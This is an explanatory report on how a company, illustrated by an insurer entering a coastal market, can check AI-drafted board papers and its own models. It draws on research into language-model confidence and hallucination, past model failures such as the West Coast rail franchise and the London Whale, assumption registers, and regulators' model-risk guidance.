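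| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's trade removes 30 points of wrong answers but also 7 points of right ones. Most companies would accept that, but a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the check improved all four models' scores.

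The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but not that a model trained under different scoring would guess less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

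Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that the transformer, the design behind most language models, continues patterns in text and can't detect when a pattern doesn't match the facts. In their view, better scoring may reduce guessing but can't remove the cause, so a reliable system needs an outside component that checks claims and blocks the ones it can't confirm. Their evidence comes from their own earlier experiments, in which the checker had a structured store of facts, and no such store exists for most of what goes into a board paper.

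They also claim that a model that declines to answer is only reproducing another pattern. That may be true, but the pattern is still useful if the model declines more often when its answer would have been wrong, and researchers can measure whether it does.

There is also a mathematical argument that errors are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable truth across all inputs. The proof is compatible with the argument about incentives, because a model that can't answer everything correctly can still decline to answer. Some newer tests reward declining. For example, the benchmark introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores a wrong guess below an abstention.

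### How well do recent models do?

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of how well models assess their own answers. Researchers call this ability metacognition, the psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking. In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

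The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. This means that Opus 4.6 gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about four times in five. Newer and more capable models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, while GPT-oss-20B, a smaller model from the same company, scored 0.793.

Some of the progress between generations was also less useful than it looked. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, up from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it corrected most of the older model's confident mistakes. But its average confidence was still 90.8 on the 32 questions it newly got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's improvement would help a checker more, because its average confidence on the errors it shared with Opus 4.1 fell from 89.1 to 81.2.

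Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). That is mildly encouraging for board papers, but a model's subject scores aren't a sound basis for choosing it, because they changed too much when Cacioli split the questions in half.

The study is by a single independent researcher, and its first version contained a serious mistake. For one model, 980 of the 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that his software had filled in. The corrected version excludes them. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a drafted market analysis.

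A small change in how someone asks for confidence can matter. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their scores on that test did not predict their scores on this one (the rank correlation was 0.00).

Servajean and Servajean point out another problem with AUROC, which is that it tends to rise when the task is easier. They correct for this with a measure from psychology that compares two values of d′. The first measures how well the model does the task itself, and the second is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing the second by the first shows how much of the available information went into the ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

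The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each model did 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings captured some of the available information but never all of it. GPT-5's ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but its AUROC was lower on harder tasks. A good AUROC in an easy pilot may therefore fall when the company moves to harder questions.

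*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that models' stated confidence was "essentially uncorrelated with true accuracy" before special training, which then improved it substantially across 10 models and 5 datasets. The disagreement with Cacioli may arise partly because this paper tested a model's confidence that it knows the answer, rather than its assessment of an answer it has already given.

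*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. If that is right, a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks. It could still help an analyst decide what to check, but it would be a poor guide to mistakes specific to that model.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, although special instructions and training help. It also describes a study in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could report on its own decision processes about as well as people can. This ability may be developing quickly, and newer models could do better.

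Models still answer too often when the penalty for errors is high. When Kalai and colleagues told four models that they would lose three or nine points for an error, the models declined more often but still gave so many wrong answers that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Errors that the signals miss

In the *Nature* experiment, 14% of GPT-5's answers were wrong even though the model had judged its two responses consistent. These errors made up a quarter of the answers it still gave. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error in *Too Consistent to Detect* by looking for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples.

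Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors, where the answers varied. On consistent errors it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance level and sometimes worse. Token probabilities and asking the model whether its answer was true also did much worse on consistent errors. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. These were fairly small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current ones.

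A second model can help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the internal activity of both models, and it caught more of the consistent errors. Most companies can't do this with a commercial chatbot, but they can compare answers from two suppliers' models, a cruder check that the experiment did not test. That check would have worked on one example in *Nature*, where Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers.

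A false premise in the question can produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose an analyst asks which section of the coastal building code requires storm shutters, but no section does. The model may name section 12 every time. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, so it would wrongly indicate that this answer is reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a test that includes questions about invented things and about events after the model's training ended, which ordinary exam questions don't cover.

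Outdated sources are a similar problem. If regulators changed the capital requirement in June and the model learned the old one, ten answers may agree on the old figure. A web search helps only if it finds the new rule. If every attempt retrieves the same old page, agreement shows only that the model read that page consistently.

Small chances of error also add up over a long report. Suppose a background section makes 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is only about 45%. A single confidence figure for the whole section is of little use, because the analyst can't tell from it which claim to check.

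Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and software measured how much the answers varied. This method found false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

Splitting a report into claims and checking each one can't reveal what the report leaves out. If a summary drops the paragraph on storm losses, every remaining claim may still be correct and consistent. Checking claims separately also doesn't test whether the conclusion follows from them.

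### What a company could use today

The most reliable way to check a drafted paper is still to open its sources. A confidence score would have added little in the case of Deloitte's invented book, and it adds little for quotations, legal citations and most published figures. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that checks based on a model's own consistency fail when the model is overconfident about a fact, whereas retrieval-based checks compare its output with outside evidence.

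Confidence signals are more useful when there are too many claims to check at once, or when checking one takes days. The analyst can list the claims that the recommendation depends on and ask the model about each one several times, in new conversations, then ask another supplier's model. The questions should be neutral. "What capital does a new home insurer need?" is better than "Is it right that a new insurer needs £20 million?", because some tools tend to give the answer that the question suggests. The analyst should first check the claims for which the answers differ, but important claims still need checking against the source even if the answers match.

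It is also worth telling the model the consequences of an error, because models in both the *Nature* experiment and Servajean and Servajean's became more cautious when the instructions described the risk. A model's stated confidence can help in deciding what to check first, but it shouldn't appear in the board paper as a probability unless the company has tested that model on similar questions. Such testing wouldn't show whether seeing the number helps directors make better decisions.

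To judge how reliable the claims forecast is, the insurer should use the forecasting model's record on past cases rather than a language model's opinion of the forecast. If there are enough comparable cases, conformal prediction is a good way to turn that record into a 90% range. The analyst should then confirm on further cases that the range contains about 90% of outcomes.

The coast is harder because the company has never insured a house there. It could buy claims records from another insurer or a reinsurer, test how the model performs on the coastal houses in them, and then build the range from those records. Without such records, management can still show the board a range based on assumptions about storms and building quality, but could not justify calling it a 90% range.

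## How can management find a model's weak areas and the assumptions that matter?

In 2012, the British government cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after discovering serious flaws in how officials had assessed the bids, including that they had misread the results of their own model. The insurer's management could make a similar mistake with its claims forecast. A confidence score from the model would not reveal the mistake, because people can misunderstand the result of a sound calculation.

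### The West Coast franchise

The winner would have run the trains for just over 13 years through a separate company with little money of its own. If that company failed, the government would have had to step in. To reduce the risk, the Department for Transport could require the bidder's parent company to promise a loan, and riskier bids required larger loans.

According to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), officials sized these loans with a model they had built for another purpose, which was to help design a scheme for sharing revenue risk between the government and the operator. The model simulated 500 economic scenarios. Officials told bidders they would increase the loan in the model until the risk of default fell to an acceptable level, which they had set internally at 4.4% of the scenarios.

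The model converted cash amounts into 2010 prices and did not convert them back. Officials read the results as cash amounts that already included future inflation, so the loan figures they considered were nearly 50% too low. The model also assumed that rail revenue would fall by about 1.4% for each 1% fall in GDP, while the guidance to bidders used 1.8%. With 1.8% in the model, some of the required loans would have been two to three times what the department asked for.

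Several reviews failed to stop this. Interviewees described an internal review of the model, but the inquiry found no record of an audit. The department usually hired outside financial advisers for franchise competitions but did not this time. In May and June 2012, internal auditors found that the controls of the committee that would set the loans "operated effectively", but they had reviewed the committee's procedures and not the model.

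The paper that committee members received before their 27 June meeting had blank columns for the risk adjustments. The committee departed from the published method and used its own judgement to set loans of £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin. In August, officials wrongly told the minister in writing that the loan left a 4.4% chance of default. Staff had not agreed on the loan's main purpose, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

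The department named First the winner on 15 August and cancelled the competition on 3 October. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost at £50 million or more, mostly compensation to bidders (UK Parliament, *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*). The inquiry did not decide whether First would still have won without the errors, and the model was only part of the problem. But a reviewer could have caught the inflation mistake by asking which year's prices the figures were in.

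### The Macpherson review and the Aqua Book

The collapse prompted the Treasury to review how the whole government used models, as the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) recounts. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, led the review. Departments identified just under 500 models that drove major decisions or in which an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Only about a third had undergone any formal audit, according to HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013). Macpherson's team did not treat this as a failure in itself, because a simple, low-risk model may not need a formal audit.

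Two of the eight recommendations would suit a company's board papers. Each important model should have a single named owner, and any major submission that uses its results should summarise the checks and confirm that users understand the main assumptions and limitations. If there was no time for proper checks, the submission should state this. HM Treasury also warned that it is "dangerously tempting" to assume a model that worked in one area will work in a similar one. The insurer would be making this assumption if it used its inland model on the coast.

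The review led to HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book*, first published in 2015, which explains how government analysts should check their work. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), adds guidance on AI and other models whose workings are hard to inspect. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which analysts must either follow or give a reason for not following. It requires someone other than the analyst to check the analysis, and it requires the analyst to describe the analysis's limitations.

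Analysts should keep a log that describes each assumption, its effect on the result and how reliable it is. The log should also show who made the assumption, when and why, and who approved it. At the design stage, analysts should search systematically for sources of uncertainty that could push the result outside the acceptable margin of error, then estimate how much each one matters.

The person who commissions the analysis should tell the analyst about any known uncertainty and, if possible, how much uncertainty is acceptable for the decision. They should approve the written specification and respect the limits on how the results can be used. In a company, this person is often the executive who wants the proposal approved, which is a good reason for the checker to report to somebody else.

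The guidance is written for government, so the insurer does not have to follow it. It also explains who should check and what to record much better than it explains how to find a weak area.

### Testing by type of case

Suppose the insurer tests its claims-sorting system on past claims and finds that it is right 92% of the time. Nine-tenths of those claims came from inland houses, where it was right 95% of the time. On the coastal tenth, it was right only 65% of the time:

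0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%

If 60% of claims in the new region come from houses near the sea, the same system would be right only 77% of the time (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65%), even though its accuracy on each kind of claim would be unchanged.

An analyst can find weak areas by grouping the test results by type of case. The most useful groups are cases the decision concerns, cases that were rare in the model's training data, and cases where a mistake has serious consequences. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because some will look weak by chance. If an analyst tests 20 groups and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The analyst should therefore use new cases to retest any group that looks weak.

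For a forecast, the direction of the errors also matters. If half the coastal forecasts are 30% too high and half are 30% too low, many of the errors cancel out in the yearly total. If actual costs are always 30% above the forecast, a forecast of £41 million means actual costs of about £53 million.

Splitting the results leaves fewer cases in each group. If the test used 200 claims, only about 20 were coastal. Getting 13 of those 20 right gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 82% for the true accuracy. With 130 right out of 200 coastal claims, the interval narrows to about 58% to 71%. The insurer should test extra coastal claims, then weight the groups by their real shares of claims when it calculates the overall figure.

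A perfect result can also be weak evidence. Suppose staff check 50 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^50. This equals 5% when p is 5.8%, so an error rate of about 6% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. If the system handles 10,000 claims a year, that could mean nearly 600 mistakes. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more at the same confidence level, the insurer would need 299 checks with no errors.

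This calculation assumes that the claims are a random sample and that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 5.8% to 7.3%. The limit can be much higher if somebody picked 50 easy claims.

### Back-testing, baselines and changed conditions

To back-test its forecast, the insurer pretends that it is making the forecast at an earlier date. An analyst could build the model with data up to 2020, forecast 2021 and compare the result with what happened. They would then add the 2021 data, forecast 2022, and continue up to the latest complete year.

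In a back-test, the analyst must use only information that was available at the time of the forecast. Some claims take more than a year to settle, so the final cost of a storm in December 2020 was not known in January 2021. A back-test that uses that cost will make the model look better than it was. Language models are especially hard to back-test because their training text may describe the events they are supposed to forecast. A model trained in 2026 may reproduce reports of the 2024 storms instead of forecasting them.

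Five yearly forecasts also provide only five tests of the model. If a disastrous storm year occurs one year in ten on average, any five-year period has a 59% chance of containing none. The back-test would then measure only how the model performs in ordinary years, when the board may be more worried about disastrous ones.

Management should compare the model's results with a simple baseline. For the cost forecast, this could be last year's cost per house multiplied by the number of houses. If that method misses by 7% on average and the model misses by 6%, the model adds little and may not justify the extra cost or the difficulty of explaining it. The claims-sorting system's 92% accuracy may also be only a small improvement. If 90% of claims belong in the routine queue, a rule that sends every claim there is right 90% of the time. That rule would find none of the unusual claims, so the insurer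 should compare the system and the rule on those claims separately.

Even a model that beats the baseline can fail when conditions change. A change in the mix of cases is the easier kind to spot. Before the launch, an analyst can compare the new region's houses with those in the training data by age, building type and distance from the sea. If almost none of the training houses were within a kilometre of the sea, the model's predictions for houses that close are guesses based on inland patterns.

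The relationship between the inputs and the result can also change. The same storm may damage the same houses but cost more because builders have raised their prices. Looking at the houses won't reveal this, so the insurer has to keep comparing forecasts with actual costs. Six monthly forecasts in a row that are too low would be a warning, because this would happen only about one time in 64 if the monthly errors were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low.

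The Government Analysis Function recommends deciding in advance what would trigger retraining. It also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without reviewing it. A sunset date would help when management copies a forecast from one year's board paper into the next.

### Models that the company cannot inspect

The insurer is buying its claims-sorting system, and the supplier may refuse to reveal how it works, but management can still test what the system does. For models whose workings are hidden, the Government Analysis Function advises putting more weight on checking the outputs, with help from subject experts.

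The insurer could start with several hundred of its own past claims that the supplier has never seen, including many from the coast. Experienced claims handlers should categorise each one without seeing the system's answer, because they might defer to it. Two handlers should assess at least some of the same claims. If they agree on only 90% of these, a supplier that claims 94% accuracy should explain what it counted as a correct answer.

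The analyst can then run the claims through the system and split the results by type. They can also change details that should make no difference, such as the customer's name or the order of two sentences, and see whether the category changes. This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

The company should keep the test claims away from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to them. It should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, and the contract should require the supplier to announce such changes. A company with no past claims of the relevant kind can run the system alongside its staff for a few months without letting it make decisions.

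### Checking AI-drafted text claim by claim

Management can do the equivalent for a language model's draft by checking individual claims against their sources. A reviewer who did not write the draft splits it into statements that can be true or false. For example, "The region has 100,000 suitable houses, and their number is growing by 2% a year" contains two claims, which may need different sources.

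For each claim, the reviewer opens the source and looks for the passage that supports it. The number, year, unit and place should all match, and a quotation should match word for word. The reviewer should also check whether the draft has dropped a qualification, for example by turning "could rise by up to 20%" into "will rise by 20%", and repeat any calculations. The reviewer then labels each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or no source found. The last label matters because a hurried reviewer may let a claim through without a source if it could still be true.

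People make these mistakes too, and the same check would have helped in the West Coast case. Officials told the minister that they had calculated the size of the £190 million loan so that the chance of default would be 4.4%. A reviewer who traced the amount to its source would have found that the committee had set it partly by judgement.

If the draft is too long to check in full, the reviewer should check every claim that the recommendation depends on and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives an idea of how careful the drafting was, but finding no errors in 50 claims does not show that the others are correct, because the calculation for 50 clean checks also applies here.

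### An assumption register

Some of the most important claims have no source because they are assumptions about the future. A register lists each assumption with the evidence for it, an owner who has to defend it and the date someone last checked it.

Suppose the insurer expects to insure 100,000 houses at an average premium of £600, which brings in £60 million a year. It expects £20 million in storm claims, £21 million in other claims and £13 million in running costs. That leaves a profit of £6 million. Part of the register might look like this:

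| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Last checked | Profit falls to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 severe storms a year | 30 storms in 20 years | Head of pricing | March 2026 | 1.95 a year (30% more) |
| £13.3 million in claims per storm | Another insurer's records | Head of claims | May 2026 | £17.3 million (30% more) |
| £600 average premium | Three competitors' prices | Head of sales | June 2026 | £540 (10% less) |
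| £13 million running costs | Supplier's estimate of AI savings | Head of operations | January 2026 | £19 million (46% more) |

The last column gives the *break-even value*, the value of an assumption at which the recommendation changes. The analyst finds it by changing one assumption, with the others held fixed, until the profit disappears. Working out how the result responds to such changes is called sensitivity analysis.

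How worrying an assumption is depends on how plausible its break-even value is, so the premium isn't necessarily the most worrying one, even though it has the smallest percentage margin. With 30 storms in 20 years, a standard 95% interval for the true average runs from about 1.0 to 2.1 storms a year, assuming storms are independent. The break-even value of 1.95 is inside that range, so the insurer cannot use the storm record alone to rule out a loss, even if the climate stays the same.

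The estimate of AI savings rests on weaker evidence because it comes from the supplier. But even if the system saves nothing and running costs rise to £15 million, the plan still makes £4 million. Management should correct the estimate, but it is not a key assumption. A reviewer who looked only at the quality of the evidence would have spent time on the wrong assumption.

The hardest assumptions to register are the ones nobody noticed making. An analyst can find some of them by going through the spreadsheet and asking where each typed-in number came from, and by asking of each dataset why the future should resemble the past. It also helps to have the team imagine that the project has failed after two years and explain why. The register should also record units and price years, because a wrong assumption about these made the West Coast loans look too small.

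### Why changing one assumption at a time can mislead

If storms become 20% more frequent, storm claims rise from £20 million to £24 million and the profit falls to £2 million. The result is the same if each storm instead costs 20% more, so the plan appears able to withstand either change.

If both happen, storm claims rise to £28.8 million (£20 million × 1.2 × 1.2) and the insurer loses £2.8 million a year. Most of the £8.8 million rise in claims is the sum of the two separate £4 million increases. The other £0.8 million comes from the extra storms also costing more.

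Each break-even value in the register therefore holds only if the other assumptions are correct. If each storm costs 20% more than assumed, the break-even point for storm frequency drops from 30% above the assumed rate to about 8% above it. A board that saw only the 30% figure might think it had a large margin for error.

Frequent storms may also make expensive repairs more likely, because many homeowners need a builder at once and builders can charge more. In that case, multiplying the two separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of both.

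A good next step is to test a few combinations that have a plausible common cause, such as a stormy year with a shortage of builders. The insurer can also run a simulation that draws a value for every assumption thousands of times and counts how often the plan loses money. The simulation needs a range for each assumption and an estimate of which ones move together. If those inputs are guesses, the resulting percentage is also a guess, no matter how many times the simulation runs.

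A simulation also doesn't test the assumptions it keeps fixed. The West Coast model varied the economy across 500 scenarios but used the same link between GDP and rail revenue in all of them. For the Department for Transport's inquiry, the accountants Ernst & Young tested the loans using the stronger link from the guidance to bidders, and the default rate was about 30% instead of the intended 4.4%.

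## Which doubts should go to the board, and what stops them from getting there?

After testing its models and checking its draft, the insurer's management may have dozens of doubts about a single decision paper. Staff can settle most of them. If a population figure has no source, for example, someone can spend an afternoon finding one, and the directors don't need to know. Other doubts need escalation, which means passing them to a higher authority because staff should not settle them alone.

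### A test for escalation

A doubt should go to the board only if it is material, meaning that an error would be large enough to change the decision or its consequences. In the insurer's plan, the storm rate is material because an error in it could turn the expected profit into a loss, whereas an error in the supplier's estimate of AI savings could not.

Management also has to estimate the chance of such an error. A standard calculation using only the region's 20-year storm record gives a 7% or 8% chance that the true rate is above the break-even value of 1.95 storms a year. If the climate is changing, the real chance may well be higher.

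Whether 7% is too much depends on how easily the insurer could reverse the decision. If it can stop selling coastal policies after a year and lose only its set-up costs, the board might leave the matter to management. The same 7% deserves a board discussion if the plan commits the insurer to the region for ten years.

Boards also set limits on the risks that management may take, often in a risk appetite statement. A doubt should go to the board if the company could exceed one of these limits should the doubt prove right, even if the chance is small, because multiplying chance by cost can give the same figure for a loss the company would survive and one it wouldn't. A 20% chance of losing £5 million and a 1% chance of losing £100 million both have an expected cost of £1 million, but only the second could bankrupt an insurer with £80 million of capital.

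The insurer's board could put this in a short table. The percentages here are examples, and another company might reasonably choose very different ones.

| If the claim is wrong | Decision is easy to reverse | Decision is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Little would change | Staff handle it | Staff handle it |
| The recommendation would change | Board, if the chance is 20% or more | Board, if the chance is 5% or more |
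| The company could break a board limit | Board, if the chance is 1% or more | Board, if the chance is 1% or more |

The storm rate would go to the board under the ten-year plan but stay with management under the one-year plan, unless a run of storms in that year could break a limit.

An untested claim has no percentage to compare with the table, so it should count as over the threshold if it is material.

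The paper's author should assess each doubt first, because they know the work best. Someone who doesn't report to the proposal's sponsor (the executive who wants it approved) should then make the final decision about which doubts go to the board. In an insurer, this would usually be the chief risk officer. If the author and the risk officer disagree about a material doubt, the board should hear both views.

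The board should approve the thresholds before anyone knows the results. An executive who already knows that the chance of error is 7% can usually find a plausible argument for a 10% threshold, and may sincerely believe it. Some AI developers set risk thresholds in advance for a similar reason. The board can still change a threshold that turns out to be bad, but it should do so openly and see how the results in the current paper compare with the old threshold.

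### The arithmetic of flagging

Suppose an AI-assisted paper contains 200 factual claims, of which 20 are wrong. An automatic check catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 20% of the sound ones:

- Wrong claims flagged: 20 × 80% = 16
- Sound claims flagged: 180 × 20% = 36
- Total flags: 52

Only 16 of the 52 flags (31%) point to a real error, and the check misses 4 errors. A director who looked into the first few flags would probably find mostly false alarms and might stop looking.

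Better drafting increases the share of flags that are false. If only 4 of the 200 claims were wrong, the same check would raise about 42 flags, and about 3 of them would mark actual errors.

The number becomes manageable if the company starts with the claims that affect the decision. Suppose there are 15 of these and they are wrong as often as the rest, which means 1.5 wrong claims on average. The check would flag 1.2 of the wrong claims and 2.7 of the sound ones, or about 4 in total. Staff can look into those before the paper goes out, correct any wrong figures, and tell the board only about corrections that change the recommendation and doubts they can't resolve.

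Narrowing the list doesn't make the check more accurate. Each claim still has a 2% chance of being wrong and unflagged (10% × 20%). If errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 15 claims is wrong and unflagged. But at 20 minutes per claim, people can check all 15 by hand in five hours, compared with about 67 hours for all 200, so the company has little excuse for relying on the automatic check alone.

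The weak point is choosing the 15 claims. Good first candidates are the entries in the assumption register and any claim that could move the result past a break-even value. The risk officer should approve the list, because a claim the sponsor leaves off may get no scrutiny at all.

### What bank supervisors expect boards to hear about models

Banks have used models to measure risk for decades, so their supervisors have had to consider how much boards should hear about them. In the United States, the main guidance for fifteen years was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. The two agencies expected senior management to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, both from individual models and in total. They also encouraged reports that gave decision-makers a range of estimates under different assumptions. SR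 11-7 predated generative AI, which produces text or images, and had no rules specific to it.

The Federal Reserve has replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026. The new guidance gives boards of directors no specific duties. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

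The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical forecast of loan losses but not the language model that writes up the forecast for the board. Banks must work out suitable controls for generative and agentic AI under their general risk management. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including these two types.

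A company writing its own rules can still draw on SR 26-2. If a bank has to use a model before anyone has validated it, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to inform the relevant stakeholders of the model's limitations. Those stakeholders surely include a board that is about to make a decision based on the model. The guidance also uses "materiality" differently, to mean the importance of a whole model, which depends on its purpose and how much business relies on it. An important model can contain a trivial error, so a company can't use this kind of materiality alone to decide what to escalate.

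In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) gives the board more to do. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The regulator expects the board to approve the policy on model risk, set the firm's appetite for that risk, and receive regular reports comparing the firm's model risk with that appetite. It also expects directors to challenge the outputs of the most important models and understand the conditions under which those models can fail.

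SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and is still current, with some amendments. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), the same firms have had to assess their stress-test models against it since 16 April 2026. SS1/23 has no separate regime for generative AI, but its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a language model could fall within it. A regulatory document reproduced on regalert.today describes the principles as technology-agnostic, with some factors relevant to AI, and mentions plans to build on them in 2026.

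Singapore has gone furthest on AI. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines for all financial institutions, including insurers and banks. They apply to generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight and risk management start on 7 October 2027, and those on testing, monitoring and staff capability start a year later.

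The board and senior management should set a clear risk appetite and decide who is accountable for AI risks, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports. They should also review AI policies regularly and set up internal reporting for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

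MAS's November 2025 draft proposed a dedicated AI committee for institutions with material AI risk. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, objected that most institutions already had suitable committees. It also thought the board's duties might be "overly granular" and wanted directors to set strategy and risk appetite while committees and managers handled the details. In the final version, MAS accepts existing committees if they provide adequate oversight.

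ASIFMA also argued that an AI system's risk depends more on how people use it and how much they rely on it than on its complexity. The draft had included all three factors, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. ASIFMA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is a good one for board papers. MAS considers basic policies sufficient for uses that are unlikely to do material harm, such as summarising internal meeting notes. Summarising a technical report for a board is almost the same task, but leaving out one caveat could affect a decision worth millions. A company should therefore classify the task's risk by the decision it feeds into.

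These texts cover how to manage models and AI systems as a whole. None of them has a rule that an analyst could use to decide whether a single doubtful sentence should go to the board, so the company still needs its own test.

### Why doubts disappear on the way up

A doubt can meet the test and still not reach the directors. One reason is uncertainty absorption, which happens when somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. James March and Herbert Simon described it in their classic book *Organizations* (1958).

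Suppose the insurer's analyst writes that claims will cost about £41 million a year, that the plausible range is £32 million to £53 million, and that the model performs badly near the sea. The head of pricing shortens this to "about £41 million, with some uncertainty on the coast". The finance director needs a single number for a spreadsheet and enters £41 million. The board paper then gives an expected profit of £6 million, and a director reading it cannot tell that the model had a problem.

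Nobody in this example has lied, and some absorption is necessary because directors could not run a company from raw claims data. But March and Simon pointed out that people who receive only the conclusion can hardly check it, so they have to trust the sender. Each handoff also increases the chance that a caveat is lost. If a caveat has to pass through four people and each has an 80% chance of keeping it, it reaches the board only 41% of the time.

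People are also reluctant to deliver bad news. In an experiment that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, students learned that another participant should phone home for either good or bad news. The students were less willing to pass on the full message when the news was bad, even though they were not to blame for it. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

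Speaking up is riskier at work, where the listener may control the speaker's pay. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the experience is common. The figure does not measure how many concerns go unreported.

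The proposal's sponsor has a stronger reason to leave doubts out. They may have spent a year on the coastal plan, and their bonus or reputation may depend on it. They also tend to control the summary, where they can call a doubt "technical" or "already addressed" without saying anything clearly false. After defending the plan for so long, they may sincerely think the remaining doubts are minor.

Each of these causes needs a different remedy. A rule against quoting the £41 million without its range would help with careless shortening, but it would do little about a sponsor who wants the range to look narrower.

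### The London Whale

In 2012, the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The trades belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who worked for the office in London, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The main accounts are the bank's own task force report of January 2013 and a US Senate subcommittee's report of March 2013.

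The bank measured its risk partly with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it should lose on 95 out of 100 trading days. In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Managers had told him that a new model would soon reduce the office's VaR substantially.

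The new model came into use at the end of January. The office's VaR fell from about $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. They then expanded the credit portfolio, which grew from a net size of $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

There was a case for replacing the old model, which staff believed overstated the risk. But the person who built the new model had never developed a VaR model before. The new model ran on spreadsheets that somebody had to update by copying and pasting data, and one formula contained a mistake. When calculating how much a rate had changed, it divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. A rise from 100 to 110 came out as 4.8% instead of about 9.5%.

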